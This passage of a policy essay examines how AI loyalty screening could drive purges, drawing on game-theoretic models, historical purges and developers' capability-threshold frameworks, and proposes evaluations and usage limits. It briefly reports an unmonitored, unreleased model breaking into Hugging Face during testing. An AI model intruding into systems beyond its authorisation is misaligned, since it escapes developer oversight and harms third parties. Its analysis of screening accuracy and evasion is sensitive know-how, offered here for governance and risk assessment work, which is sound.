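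The ruler in this model judges officials by their work. But an AI loyalty score would have the same problem if officers could raise it by writing cheerful messages, and harsher punishment would make that problem worse.

Very good detection can make selection worse still. *Can Mass Purges Root out Corruption?* (Wolton, Wang and Lützenrath, 2025) models officials who may be honest or corrupt and also loyal or disloyal. If the ruler can detect embezzlement so easily that nobody steals during an anti-corruption campaign, a mass purge always raises the share of corrupt officials, and the campaign turns into an ideological purge. This is probably because corrupt officials behave exactly like honest ones while being watched, so the ruler ends up judging people on something else. Corrupt officials also have more reason to work hard to survive the purge, since they can steal again later.

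An AI system that detected every suspicious payment might stop officers from taking foreign money while it was running. That would be valuable to the ruler, but he still wouldn't know who would take the money if the system failed.

### Loyalty against competence

A purge does more damage if it falls on able people, and some rulers have reason to aim it at them. *Dictators and their Viziers* (Egorov and Sonin, 2011) describes the danger a ruler faces from his chief subordinate, or vizier. A competent vizier is better at telling which plotters are worth backing, so he is more likely than a mediocre one to betray the ruler at the right moment. Weak and vulnerable rulers therefore choose loyal mediocrities, even though they could use abler help.

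For such a ruler, losing an able officer to a false positive is partly a gain. A system that gave points for talent, as the Turkish scorecard did, would be bad at detecting existing plots but might still remove the people most capable of carrying out a future one. The evidence that Stalin targeted able generals is uncertain, as the dispute over their ages shows. If he did, Egorov and Sonin's model could explain why without assuming he was irrational.

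Egorov and Sonin also point out that a dictator can punish traitors only if he survives. Officers therefore have less reason to be loyal when he looks vulnerable. If they think he has only an even chance of surviving to punish anyone, the 64-point gap at the low cutoff shrinks to 32. Accurate screening cannot fully solve this, because an officer who expects the coup to succeed before the ruler acts won't be deterred by being on the list.

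### Innocent officers who strike first

An officer who has never considered treason may start to consider it when he expects to be purged. Suppose he wants only to keep his present life, and that a failed coup would bring him the same fate as a purge. If the ruler will purge him with probability x, staying quiet saves him with probability 1 − x, so a coup is his better option if its chance of success exceeds 1 − x.

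A subordinate with a 16% chance of being purged would need a coup more than 84% likely to succeed to improve his odds, and almost no coup is that promising. If his chance of being purged were 90%, he would need a coup only more than 10% likely to succeed. Wrongful accusations are therefore most dangerous to the ruler when they concentrate on a group whose members can tell they are likely to be purged.

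Zakharov and Sonin cite Uganda in 1971 and Pakistan in 1999 as cases in which starting a purge provoked a coup. Milton Obote, Uganda's president, had turned against his army commander, Idi Amin, who seized power while Obote was at a summit in Singapore. In Pakistan, Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif dismissed the army chief, Pervez Musharraf, while Musharraf was flying home from Sri Lanka. Other generals refused to accept the dismissal and overthrew Sharif the same day.

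Obote had good reason to distrust Amin, and Sharif was an elected prime minister who had quarrelled with his army chief over policy, so neither case clearly shows a mistake driving a loyal man to revolt. But both show that a purge is dangerous to the ruler when the target has people who will act for him. Amin had troops who would follow him, and Musharraf's colleagues could act for him while he was in the air. A quartermaster flagged by a system's mistake would have neither advantage.

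The Khmer Rouge, the communist movement that ruled Cambodia, turned a whole region's officers into enemies. In May 1978 its leader, Pol Pot, sent forces into the Eastern Zone, next to Vietnam, because he suspected the cadres there of helping the Vietnamese. The zone's leader, So Phim, killed himself. Some of his men fought back, and others, including a commander called Heng Samrin, fled to Vietnam. When the Vietnamese army captured Phnom Penh in January 1979, Heng Samrin became head of the new government.

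Pol Pot's suspicion came true, at least partly because he acted on it. Vietnam had other reasons to invade, since the Khmer Rouge had been massacring people in Vietnamese border villages. The Vietnamese army might also have won without any defectors. But the purge gave Vietnam experienced Cambodians to put in charge of Cambodia, and it removed many of the troops who should have defended the border.

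Sudduth argues in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships* that dictators are more likely to eliminate rivals when those rivals are temporarily less able to mount a coup, contrary to the usual picture of a tyrant who purges when cornered. An earlier version of the argument, Koga's *Domestic Political Institutions, Leadership Survival and Conflicts in Dictatorships* (2013), describes a trade-off over time, in which eliminating rivals may provoke an immediate coup, but a ruler who survives that period faces weaker opponents afterwards.

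This may explain why the Latvian generals did not revolt, although by late 1937 many of them had little to lose. The arrests had already broken up the high command, and a general who approached a colleague could not know whether that colleague would denounce him. AI monitoring would strengthen the ruler's advantage, because the system that wrongly flagged officers would also monitor them for signs that they were organising in response. The ruler would therefore run less risk by acting on an inaccurate list.

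### Suspicion that an enemy plants

An enemy can also produce false positives on purpose, as the Turkish prosecutor accused the Gülenists of doing with ByLock. French intelligence did this to the National Liberation Front (FLN) during the Algerian war of independence. Captain Paul-Alain Léger recruited captured FLN members in Algiers and used them to spread the idea that the movement was full of French agents. By the usual account, he let a young woman prisoner see papers that implicated FLN officers, then released her, expecting her to report what she had seen.

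In 1958 Colonel Amirouche, who commanded the FLN's forces in the mountains of Kabylia, began a hunt for traitors. His men tortured suspects, who named others, and the killings spread to a neighbouring command. Estimates of the dead range from hundreds to several thousand. Many were students and other educated recruits from the cities. The rural fighters already distrusted them, and they were the hardest members for the movement to replace. The purge was a serious loss, but the FLN still won independence in 1962.

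The ruler most willing to punish the innocent is the easiest to manipulate with planted evidence. Suppose two good checks have produced a list of 7 spies and 16 loyal employees, and an enemy plants convincing evidence against another 100 loyal people. Only 6% of the people on the list are now spies. A ruler who used Yezhov's ratio would stop acting on the list, because he would need at least 9% of them to be spies. The enemy would have protected its spies but would not have got any loyal people removed. A ruler who would accept a thousand wrongful removals per spy would remove everyone on the list, including the 100 loyal people the enemy chose.

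The enemy will frame especially valuable people, such as the best codebreaker or the general it least wants to fight, so the average value of a loyal officer is far too low an estimate of the harm each planted accusation does. Language models make it easy to forge letters and chat histories in bulk, although a regime can also use AI to look for inconsistencies in them. The ruler's best protection is to require evidence that an outsider would find hard to create, such as a payment that investigators can trace through several banks. This requirement slows the purge and lets some real spies go.

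### Do rulers who purge fall sooner?

If these costs are large, rulers who purge should lose power more often, and there is some evidence that they do. Bove and Rivera (2015), in *Elite Co-optation, Repression, and Coups in Autocracies*, studied all authoritarian regimes from 1950 to 2004. Coups caused 102 of the 201 autocratic breakdowns in that period. The risk of a coup was higher when rulers purged insiders and lower when there was an elected legislature, where a ruler can bargain with the elite. Bove and Rivera argue that purges raise the risk by depleting the ruler's own base of support.

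In *Reshuffles or Dismissals?*, Baturo and Olar (2026) measured how often dictators dismissed cabinet members or moved them to posts of similar rank between 1967 and 2020, counting ordinary personnel decisions as well as dramatic purges. The median dictatorship dismissed about one in seven of its top officials each year and reshuffled about the same share. Dismissals raised the ruler's risk of losing office, while reshuffles lowered it. Both stop an official from building a following in one place, but a reshuffled official still has a career to protect.

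Their main example is Alexander Lukashenko of Belarus. Between 1994 and 2020 he had eight heads of the security police, and only one retired. The others became ambassadors, heads of state companies, a defence minister and secretaries of the Security Council. When mass protests shook his government in 2020, Lukashenko reassigned the officials who had failed to foresee them, and almost none of the elite deserted him.

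These correlations could overstate or understate the danger of purging. A ruler may purge because a coup is already likely, which would make purges look more dangerous than they are. If Sudduth is right that dictators prefer to purge when rivals are weak, purges would look safer than they are. Baturo and Olar control for earlier coups, institutions and several measures of a leader's strength, but they accept that they cannot prove cause and effect.

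Purging also has benefits that partly offset the danger. Braithwaite and Sudduth (2016) argue that removing high-ranking officers can discourage unrest by showing opponents that the regime can remove powerful people. Dictators who have just survived a coup attempt also seem to be an exception to the general pattern, since those who purge most severely afterwards tend to stay in power longer. After a failed coup, the ruler knows more about who his enemies are, and they have just lost. A purge based on a loyalty score may not work as well if no coup has revealed who those enemies are.

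This research measures what happens to rulers who remove powerful insiders, without separating wrongful removals from justified ones. Most of the evidence concerns ministers and other senior figures. An AI system would mainly flag people far below them, such as captains, who are much less likely to bring down a government if wrongly dismissed.

Baturo and Olar's findings strengthen the case for transferring the officers a system flags instead of dismissing them. A mistaken transfer harms the ruler less than a mistaken dismissal, and transfers also seem to leave him safer because the officers still hope for promotion.

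### Xi's generals

Xi Jinping has chosen to dismiss officials on an enormous scale. *Xi's Forever Purge* (Thomas and Wang, 2026) reports that the Chinese party's disciplinary bodies opened more than a million cases in 2025, almost seven times as many as in 2012, when Xi became leader. In January 2026 he removed two of the country's top generals, Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli. That left only Xi and Zhang Shengmin, the general in charge of discipline, from the seven-member Central Military Commission that took office in October 2022.

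Outsiders can't tell how many of these people were disloyal. Most of the cases are officially about corruption or discipline, and where bribes and promotions are closely connected, a general could be guilty of either and still be loyal to Xi. Wolton and colleagues' model suggests that even the ruler may find it hard to separate anti-corruption purges from political ones. They apply it to Xi's campaign, which would mean that a long anti-corruption effort could leave the party with more corrupt officials and still remove people for their politics.

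The effect on China's readiness for war is just as hard to establish. The army has not fought a major war since 1979, so nobody has seen its new commanders tested. Zhang and Liu both fought against Vietnam, and few serving Chinese officers have that experience, which no training course can quickly replace. Removing commanders who know how the army, navy and air force plan together would probably hurt a complicated operation, such as an invasion of Taiwan, more than routine patrols. But if some of the purged generals bought their posts or lied about their units' equipment, their successors may be better.

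Evidence from civilian government suggests that purges can harm the ruler. *The accountability dilemma in mass purges* (2026), a paper in the Journal of Theoretical Politics, starts from the observation that large anti-corruption campaigns in China and Vietnam have often brought bureaucratic inefficiency and economic decline. The paper concerns officials rather than soldiers, but an officer who fears an investigation has a similar reason to avoid decisions that someone might later hold against him. If officers wait for written orders during a war, their army could lose a great deal.

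Xi has so far stayed in power despite removing commanders of large forces. That fits Sudduth's argument, since the political officers and party committees in every unit make it hard for Chinese generals to organise against him. His staying in power is weak evidence that the removals were wise, because the worst damage would appear only if China had to fight a war.

### When the costs become a real limit

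Losing one loyal officer rarely matters much, but each loss matters more as replacements run out. Montagnes and Wolton's model therefore assumes that each further removal hurts the ruler more than the last. Adding the same assumption to the polygraph example changes what a ruthless ruler should do.

If every wrongful removal does him the same harm, the ruler who thinks a missed spy is a thousand times as bad as a first wrongful removal gains most from the low cutoff, which removes 1,598 loyal employees. The harm may instead rise steadily, doubling by the 1,000th wrongful removal with quick replacement and by the 100th with slow replacement. The table shows his net gain.

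| Cutoff | Constant cost | Quick replacement | Slow replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (1,598 loyal removed) | +6,402 | +5,124 | −6,374 |
| Middle (340 loyal removed) | +4,660 | +4,602 | +4,080 |
| High (39 loyal removed) | +1,961 | +1,960 | +1,953 |

When purged staff are slow to replace, the ruler loses heavily by using the low cutoff and does best with the middle one. He cares no more about innocent people than before, but he now spares more than 1,200 of them because he cannot staff his organisation without them. The shorter list still contains 68 loyal people for every spy.

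Purged staff are harder to replace when their skills take years to learn, which is why Turkey had to call back former pilots within weeks. A regime can replace a clerk in a month but may never fully replace a submarine commander. War makes the shortage more urgent because an enemy can exploit it before the replacements are ready. Stalin purged in peacetime and faced the consequences, whatever their exact size, when Germany invaded in 1941. A ruler with no powerful enemies abroad has time to let new officers learn their jobs.

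Officers' ability to act together also matters, because it can determine whether the ruler survives long enough to suffer the other consequences. A dozen generals who trust one another are more dangerous to him than a thousand officers who don't, so he can wrong many isolated people more safely than a few well-connected ones. He therefore has reason to demand better evidence before moving against a popular general than against a clerk, even though a disloyal general would be more dangerous.

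### If AI could do their jobs

AI that replaces skilled staff would weaken the limit that their scarcity places on purges. If software can do much of an intelligence analyst's or logistics planner's work, the 1,000th dismissal hurts the ruler little more than the first, and the low cutoff becomes attractive again. It would also help create two of the conditions under which the ruler in Montagnes and Wolton's model purges even successful people: removals would do the ruler little harm, and the replacements would seem more reliable than the staff they replaced.

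AI could also reduce what a ruler loses by choosing loyalty over competence, because a mediocre loyalist with a capable AI adviser might run a ministry well enough. Whether this made the ruler safer would depend on who controlled the adviser. In Egorov and Sonin's model, a mediocre vizier is safe because he can't judge when to switch sides, but an AI adviser could help him do that too.

Work done on a screen is easier to hand over to AI than leading frightened soldiers or repairing a damaged ship, so analysts and planners would lose the protection of being hard to replace sooner than sergeants and engineers. The few people who maintain the AI would become harder to replace than any of the officers it had made redundant. A false positive among these maintainers could stop a whole department's work, and the ruler would need to trust them at least as much as he once trusted his generals.

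The ruler may be in the most danger during the transition, before software has made his officers dispensable. Officers who can see this coming know that their power to resist is shrinking, which gives even loyal ones a reason to act against him early. A ruler who understands this has a reason to remove them first, on whatever evidence he has.

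## How should capability thresholds for AI take this into account?

AI developers already decide in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous enough to need special safeguards. Most of those decisions concern weapons, hacking and AI that escapes human control. To treat loyalty screening the same way, a developer would have to decide how good a model must be at finding traitors before the safeguards apply, and that depends on how many innocent people the regime using it is willing to punish.

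### How a capability threshold works

To set a capability threshold, a developer describes how AI could help cause a disaster and what ability the AI would need. The developer then tests new models for that ability and adds safeguards if a model has it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing danger, for example by helping someone with basic training make a known biological weapon. It reaches Critical if it creates a new kind of danger. OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing a High model and while developing a Critical one.

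Because attackers try to get around a model's refusals, OpenAI tests versions that rarely refuse. It treats the results as a minimum estimate of what the model can do, since users may later find ways to get more out of it. Safeguards can include training the model to refuse, monitoring for misuse, and giving access only to people the company trusts.

A capability threshold gives little protection if the developer learns too late that a model has crossed it. In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused work on its Astra model and was revising its framework. During testing, another unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI had not been monitoring that model because it had underestimated what the model could do. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra*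 announced that Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

Anthropic's approach has become less strict. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company originally promised to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and does not unconditionally promise that the company will follow those recommendations on its own. GovAI also notes that lawmakers in California, New York and the EU have built on such frameworks, so a danger that developers leave out may be missing from the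 law too.

### What the frameworks leave out

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has a capability threshold for surveillance or loyalty screening. The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in July 2026 has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems in a position to commit sabotage, and one for AI that automates research.

Anthropic addresses concentration of power mainly through its threshold for research. It worries that very fast progress in fields such as weapons could upset the global balance of power, and recommends controls strong enough to stop even a company's own chief executive from misusing AI capable of this. It leaves concerns outside catastrophic risk to its Usage Policy, which sets out what customers may do, and to its research on AI's effects on society.

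Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. It also tracked persuasion until 2025, when it moved the subject to its usage rules and misuse investigations because, it said, persuasion did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a capability level for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, but none for surveillance.

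OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy both California's law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a guide to complying with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. OpenAI evidently doesn't think either set of rules requires it to cover surveillance. The framework's manipulation category includes undermining democratic processes by swaying the public, but not by screening officials for loyalty.

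A European regulator could take a broader view, because the AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. But the Act exempts national security, which Barez and colleagues think leaves the rules in that area open to dispute. A government that screened its own officers would almost certainly call the screening a matter of national security.

The case for adding loyalty screening to OpenAI's list of tracked dangers is mixed. The company tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A purge on Stalin's scale would meet that definition, and its executions would be impossible to remedy.

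It is harder to show that the danger is new. OpenAI asks whether the same harm was possible with the tools of about 2021, and by then the Turkish navy had been scoring officers in a spreadsheet for years. But OpenAI also counts a harm as new if AI makes it possible on a larger scale, at lower cost or for a different kind of user. AI that let a small office read an entire army's messages would probably meet that condition.

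Measurement is the weakest point of a capability threshold for loyalty screening, since regimes rarely have reliable records of who was disloyal. OpenAI keeps a second list, of research categories, for abilities it cannot yet measure rigorously. Loyalty screening would fit better on that list for now.

### Twenty plotters among 20,000 officers

Suppose a ruler has 20,000 officers, 20 of whom are plotting against him, and is willing to remove 1,000 officers. If he chooses at random, he can expect to remove one plotter. If he removes the 1,000 officers scored highest by a screening system with an accuracy index of 0.90, he can expect to remove about 11 plotters and 989 loyal officers. The table gives the results for other systems, assuming that scores follow the two bell curves.

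| Accuracy index | Plotters removed | Loyal officers removed | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (guessing) | 1 | 999 | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 4 | 996 | 0.4% |
| 0.80 | 6 | 994 | 0.6% |
| 0.90 | 11 | 989 | 1.1% |
| 0.95 | 15 | 985 | 1.5% |
| 0.99 | 19 | 981 | 1.9% |
| 1.00 (perfect) | 20 | 980 | 2.0% |

Even a perfect system would have a predictive value of only 2%, because the ruler removes 1,000 people and there are only 20 plotters to find. The predictive value of about 1% for the system at 0.90 therefore doesn't show that the system is useless. If a developer added safeguards only once a model's predictive value reached 50% in a test like this one, no model would ever trigger them.

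As with the polygraph, the percentage of correct results is no better a guide, because a system that cleared everyone would score higher on it than every system in the table.

Removing 11 of the 20 plotters could well be enough to stop the coup. Suppose the plot cannot go ahead without three particular people, such as the commander of the capital's garrison and two officers who control its communications. If each has a 56% chance of being on the list, independently of the others, the chance that the ruler removes at least one of them is more than 90%. If the ruler dismissed the same number of people at random, it would be about 14%. The plotters might find a substitute, or the nine who are left might act sooner, but the screening would still help the ruler far more than random dismissals.

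By the decision rule, removing the last officer on the list makes sense to the ruler only if he cares so little about the innocent that he would accept about 260 wrongful removals to catch one more plotter. Basing a capability threshold on predictive value means assuming that the user would never accept that.

Such a threshold also doesn't account for the harm that correct flags can do. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* gives the example of South Korea in 2024, when several military commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis and probably prevented something worse. If a president had screened for officers who might refuse and removed those commanders in advance, the flags would have been correct by his definition of disloyalty. Requiring more accuracy would protect officers who would have obeyed him but leave everyone else in more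 danger.

### What to measure instead

A more useful measure is the number of plotters a system finds for a fixed number of removals. Since evaluators don't know how many people a ruler would be willing to remove, they should try several numbers. In the same army, the system at 0.90 would find about 4 plotters in 100 removals, 11 in 1,000 and 17 in 5,000. Random removals would catch an average of 0.1, 1 and 5. Removing 5,000 people would do the most damage to the plot, even though the ratio of plotters found by the system to those found by chance is highest at 100 removals.

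Few rulers choose at random, though, so evaluators should also measure the gain over informers and existing vetting. Suppose these older methods have an accuracy index of 0.80 and find 6 plotters in 1,000 removals. Adding an AI system with an index of 0.90 would raise the total to about 14 if the two made independent errors. If the older methods added no information beyond what the AI already used, the total would be 11. An AI system that reached 0.80 only by summarising the informers' reports would find six times as many plotters as random selection, but no more than the ruler would find without it.

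An AI system that finds no more plotters than human analysts would may still reduce the number of trusted staff a ruler needs. If an analyst needs a week to go through one officer's file and messages, reviewing 20,000 officers every year takes more than 400 analysts. If software does the first reading and an analyst spends an hour on each of the 1,000 highest scores, one person can finish in about six months. Evaluators should therefore compare how much money and how many hours of trusted human work, including engineers' hours, each method needs to find the same number of plotters.

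Evaluators should separately test how well the system performs against people who are hiding. If the index fell from 0.90 to 0.70 once plotters knew about the system, 1,000 removals would catch only 4 plotters instead of 11. The test should give plotters several attempts to lower their scores and let them use AI. Evaluators should also record how much concealment slows the plot, because if officers avoid detection by never discussing their plans, the ruler has stopped the coup without catching anyone.

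A system can also deter people because they believe it works, just as the fake lie detector persuaded students to confess. Researchers can measure this by telling people different things about the same system and counting how many still risk disobeying. But the effect depends more on the system's reputation than on the model. If a company announced that its new model had crossed a capability threshold for detecting disloyalty, it would be advertising the model to dictators and frightening their officers. Publishing error rates would be safer if they were high enough to make officers doubt the system.

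### How to test without real suspects

Evaluators can measure most of this by simulating, for example, an army of 20,000 officers, with careers, messages and payments, and hiding 20 conspirators among them. They would need to simulate more than one army, because a system that catches 11 conspirators on average could easily catch 7 or 15 in a single run. Averaging the results from 50 armies would put the estimate within about one conspirator of the true average.

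Evaluators could get a rough baseline by simulating informers who can each overhear a few conversations. To measure how much AI reduces the staff needed, they could time human analysts working through the simulated files with and without it. This second test is probably the most reliable of the tests, because real people would be doing realistic work.

Simulated plotters do only what their creators imagine a plotter would do. If a language model wrote their messages, another language model might recognise quirks in the writing that no real plotter would share, and the test would exaggerate how dangerous the system was. The test could also understate the danger, because a real army holds decades of records and gossip that no simulation reproduces.

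Volunteers could supply more natural behaviour. Several hundred adults might play the staff of a fictional organisation for a few weeks, using accounts created for the game. The organisers would secretly invite some of them to join a plot for a larger prize, which they would lose if the screening system ranked them among the most suspicious players. The organisers could tell some groups that the system is 60% accurate and others that it is 99% accurate, to test how the accuracy players believe it has affects their willingness to join. The volunteers would need to consent to being misled and hear the truth afterwards. The organisers would not need anyone's private messages or real political opinions, and could delete the game's records at the end.

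Players in the game stand to lose only a prize, while real plotters risk execution. That danger might make plotters more careful and so harder to catch, or more nervous and so easier to catch. A game lasting a few weeks also cannot reproduce the friendships and grievances of a long military career. And because the organisers choose whom to invite, the game would show how well a system detects people who have joined a plot, but little about whether it can predict who would start one.

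Any good test of this kind could also help a regime build the system that the evaluators fear, because the regime could train a model on the test's thousands of simulated plots. Evaluators should therefore keep the data private and publish only general results. They should also train the model on some of the simulated armies before testing it on the rest, because a regime would train its model on its own files.

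### One capability threshold or several?

One option is to set a single capability threshold for everybody, based on what the least scrupulous likely user could do. Developers already assess biological weapons risk this way, asking what a would-be terrorist could do with a model even though most people who ask about biology are harmless. A single threshold makes sense because developers cannot know who will eventually use a model, and because governments change. Turkey still had elections and defence lawyers when its navy began scoring officers.

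But this capability threshold would be very low. A ruler who is willing to remove thousands of people can benefit from a mediocre system, so models that companies use to sort job applications or look for fraud might cross it. Developers would then have to restrict much harmless work or, more likely, ignore the threshold.

The other option is to set different capability thresholds for different types of user. The earlier comparison of two rulers showed that the same model can be almost harmless with one user and very dangerous with another. A security agency that must investigate every flag and defend its decisions in court could reasonably use a more capable model than a dictator could.

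But somebody has to decide which governments belong in which group. If the developer decides, it has to judge its own customers, possibly including the government that regulates it, and it has the most reason to be lenient when the contract is large. Its judgement may also be out of date, because a government can turn to purges within days of a failed coup, long before a company reviews its list of trusted customers.

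A single low capability threshold with different access rules for different users seems the better compromise. Once a model crossed it, the developer would have to start checking who wanted to use the model for screening and how, but nothing would be banned. Companies already do something similar. OpenAI accepts limiting access to only trusted people as a possible safeguard, and Anthropic exempts some trusted users from its filters against chemical and biological misuse.

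The checks should focus on what happens to people after they are flagged, since a country's reputation may be years out of date. The developer can ask whether investigators must find proof before anyone loses a job or goes to prison, and whether the accused can see the evidence and appeal to someone outside the chain of command. In Xinjiang, officials had orders to send people to the camps if they could not rule out suspicion, so a better model would not have made the procedure safe. A regime can lie about its procedures, but this is harder if the developer insists on outside inspection.

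Anthropic's policy also suggests a way to avoid restricting every program that can sort text. Its threshold for sabotage depends on how capable an AI system is, but also on how heavily people rely on it and what it can access. A threshold for loyalty screening could apply when someone connects a capable model to an army's messages and personnel files. This would not affect most ordinary users, but it would work only if the developer knew about the connection.

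### What a capability threshold cannot stop

Existing technology may already exceed any capability threshold low enough to matter. Neither Turkey's scorecard nor Xinjiang's police platform used today's language models. GPT-4o scored about 0.80 when guessing Americans' political parties. If plotters were equally easy to spot, the same score would be enough to find six of the 20 plotters in the example.

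Developers could define the threshold as an improvement on what regimes already have, such as catching twice as many plotters for the same number of removals, or catching the same number of plotters with a tenth of the trusted staff. Any such figure would be somewhat arbitrary, but so is the one in Anthropic's threshold for automated research, which depends partly on a doubling in the pace of AI progress. Anthropic admits that this threshold has been difficult to measure. A threshold for loyalty screening would probably be harder still, because treason is harder to observe than AI progress.

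Openly released models are a harder problem. Anyone can download them, remove their refusals and run them on private computers, where the developer can't see how they are used. A state with its own AI companies doesn't need foreign models.

A company may also see little point in holding back if its rivals do not. OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must publicly admit the change, stay more cautious than the other developer and not meaningfully increase the overall risk. If a similar clause covered loyalty screening, one capable open model might trigger it.

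A capability threshold could still delay some regimes. A downloaded model has to work with old personnel databases, intercepted messages and bank records, and somebody has to keep the system running. Many governments would want a contractor to do this work. A developer could refuse such contracts once its models crossed the threshold, and this might achieve more than training the models to refuse.

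The third difficulty is that the same ability has lawful uses. Governments need to catch spies, and companies need to stop employees from stealing secrets. Anthropic itself plans to log all its critical AI-development work and have AI search the logs for, among other things, "concerning behavior by insiders (humans as well as AI systems themselves)". It has good reason to, because a dishonest employee could steal a model or secretly alter it, and an AI that refused to look for disloyal insiders could not help prevent either.

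The model may have no way to tell these uses apart. A request to find officers who copy secret files and meet foreigners could come from a counter-espionage unit or from a ruler who wants an excuse for a purge, and the messages the model reads would be the same in both cases.

### Limits on use

Because the purpose matters, it may be better to restrict how governments use AI than to restrict its capabilities. Forethought wants legislatures to set rules for how governments buy and use AI, especially in the military, intelligence, surveillance and punitive law enforcement. In the United States, Congress has to pass military and intelligence bills every year, which gives reformers a regular chance to add such rules. Forethought adds that a recent dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War has drawn Congress's attention to surveillance and autonomous weapons.

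Forethought proposes requiring agencies to log their use of AI and keep the logs as federal records. Software could alert a court or a congressional committee to suspicious behaviour by the AI. Government auditors would have more capacity to inspect AI in national security work, and whistleblowers in secret agencies could speak to Congress.

Logs would help auditors assess loyalty screening because they could show who asked for a list of names, what they meant by "disloyal" and what happened to the people on it. An auditor who knew only a system's accuracy could not tell whether it was being used to find spies or officers likely to refuse a president's orders, but the instructions would make this clear. Forethought argues that AI is in principle easier to audit than people because it leaves written records of its work. A ruler who used AI to plan a purge might therefore leave more evidence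 than one who privately told his police chief the names, but this would help only if someone independent could read the logs.

Forethought also supports training government AI to follow the law and not just its instructions, or at least to refuse to help undermine the constitution. That could stop an official from ordering an illegal purge. It would help less where the ruler can make the purge legal, as Turkey's government did when it dismissed thousands of officers by emergency decree.

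In its study of coups, Forethought recommends that companies include rules against helping with coups in their terms for government customers, with technical enforcement so that a leader cannot simply remove them. It also recommends that government AI not serve partisan interests and that armies buy from several suppliers. A ruler who wanted to replace military vetting with a test of personal loyalty might then need the cooperation of more than one company.

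A company that bans political screening will struggle to check whether a government customer complies. Forethought points out that government contracts often forbid the company to retain any data and that much of the work is secret, so the ban depends largely on the customer's honesty. Forethought therefore also suggests that AI researchers agree among themselves on uses they will not support and threaten a boycott if their employers support those uses. These researchers are hard to replace, which gives them some bargaining power for now.

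Barez and colleagues propose technical protections for the public. One is differential privacy, which adds random noise to data or to a model's training so that the results reveal very little about any one person. Another is explanations that a court could rely on when someone challenges an automated decision. They note that legislators learned about some tools only after leaks, such as the Dutch government's system for scoring suspected welfare fraud and a US programme for scoring air travellers.

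These protections would do less for a regime's own staff. Differential privacy defeats the purpose of a system meant to single out individuals, so a ruler who owns the data would not add it. Better explanations help an officer only if an independent court will hear the case. Privacy tools that officers can use themselves are harder for a ruler to block, but Forethought acknowledges that they can also shield collusion. These tools would protect a foreign spy as well as an officer worried about an illegal order.

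Forethought's study of coups proposes measures designed for democracies, and most of them need a legislature, court or press that the ruler does not control. They could prevent an elected leader from building a personal loyalty system while those institutions still work. Other countries and companies can do little against an established dictator except refuse to supply models, engineers and maintenance.

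Forethought accepts that restrictions could slow the use of AI in government, which is dangerous if a democracy's enemies do not slow down. That is a serious objection to limits on military planning or intelligence analysis, but a weak one to a ban on scoring officers for loyalty to a particular leader. An army can fight without knowing whether its officers like the president, though it does need to know whether they are spying for an enemy.
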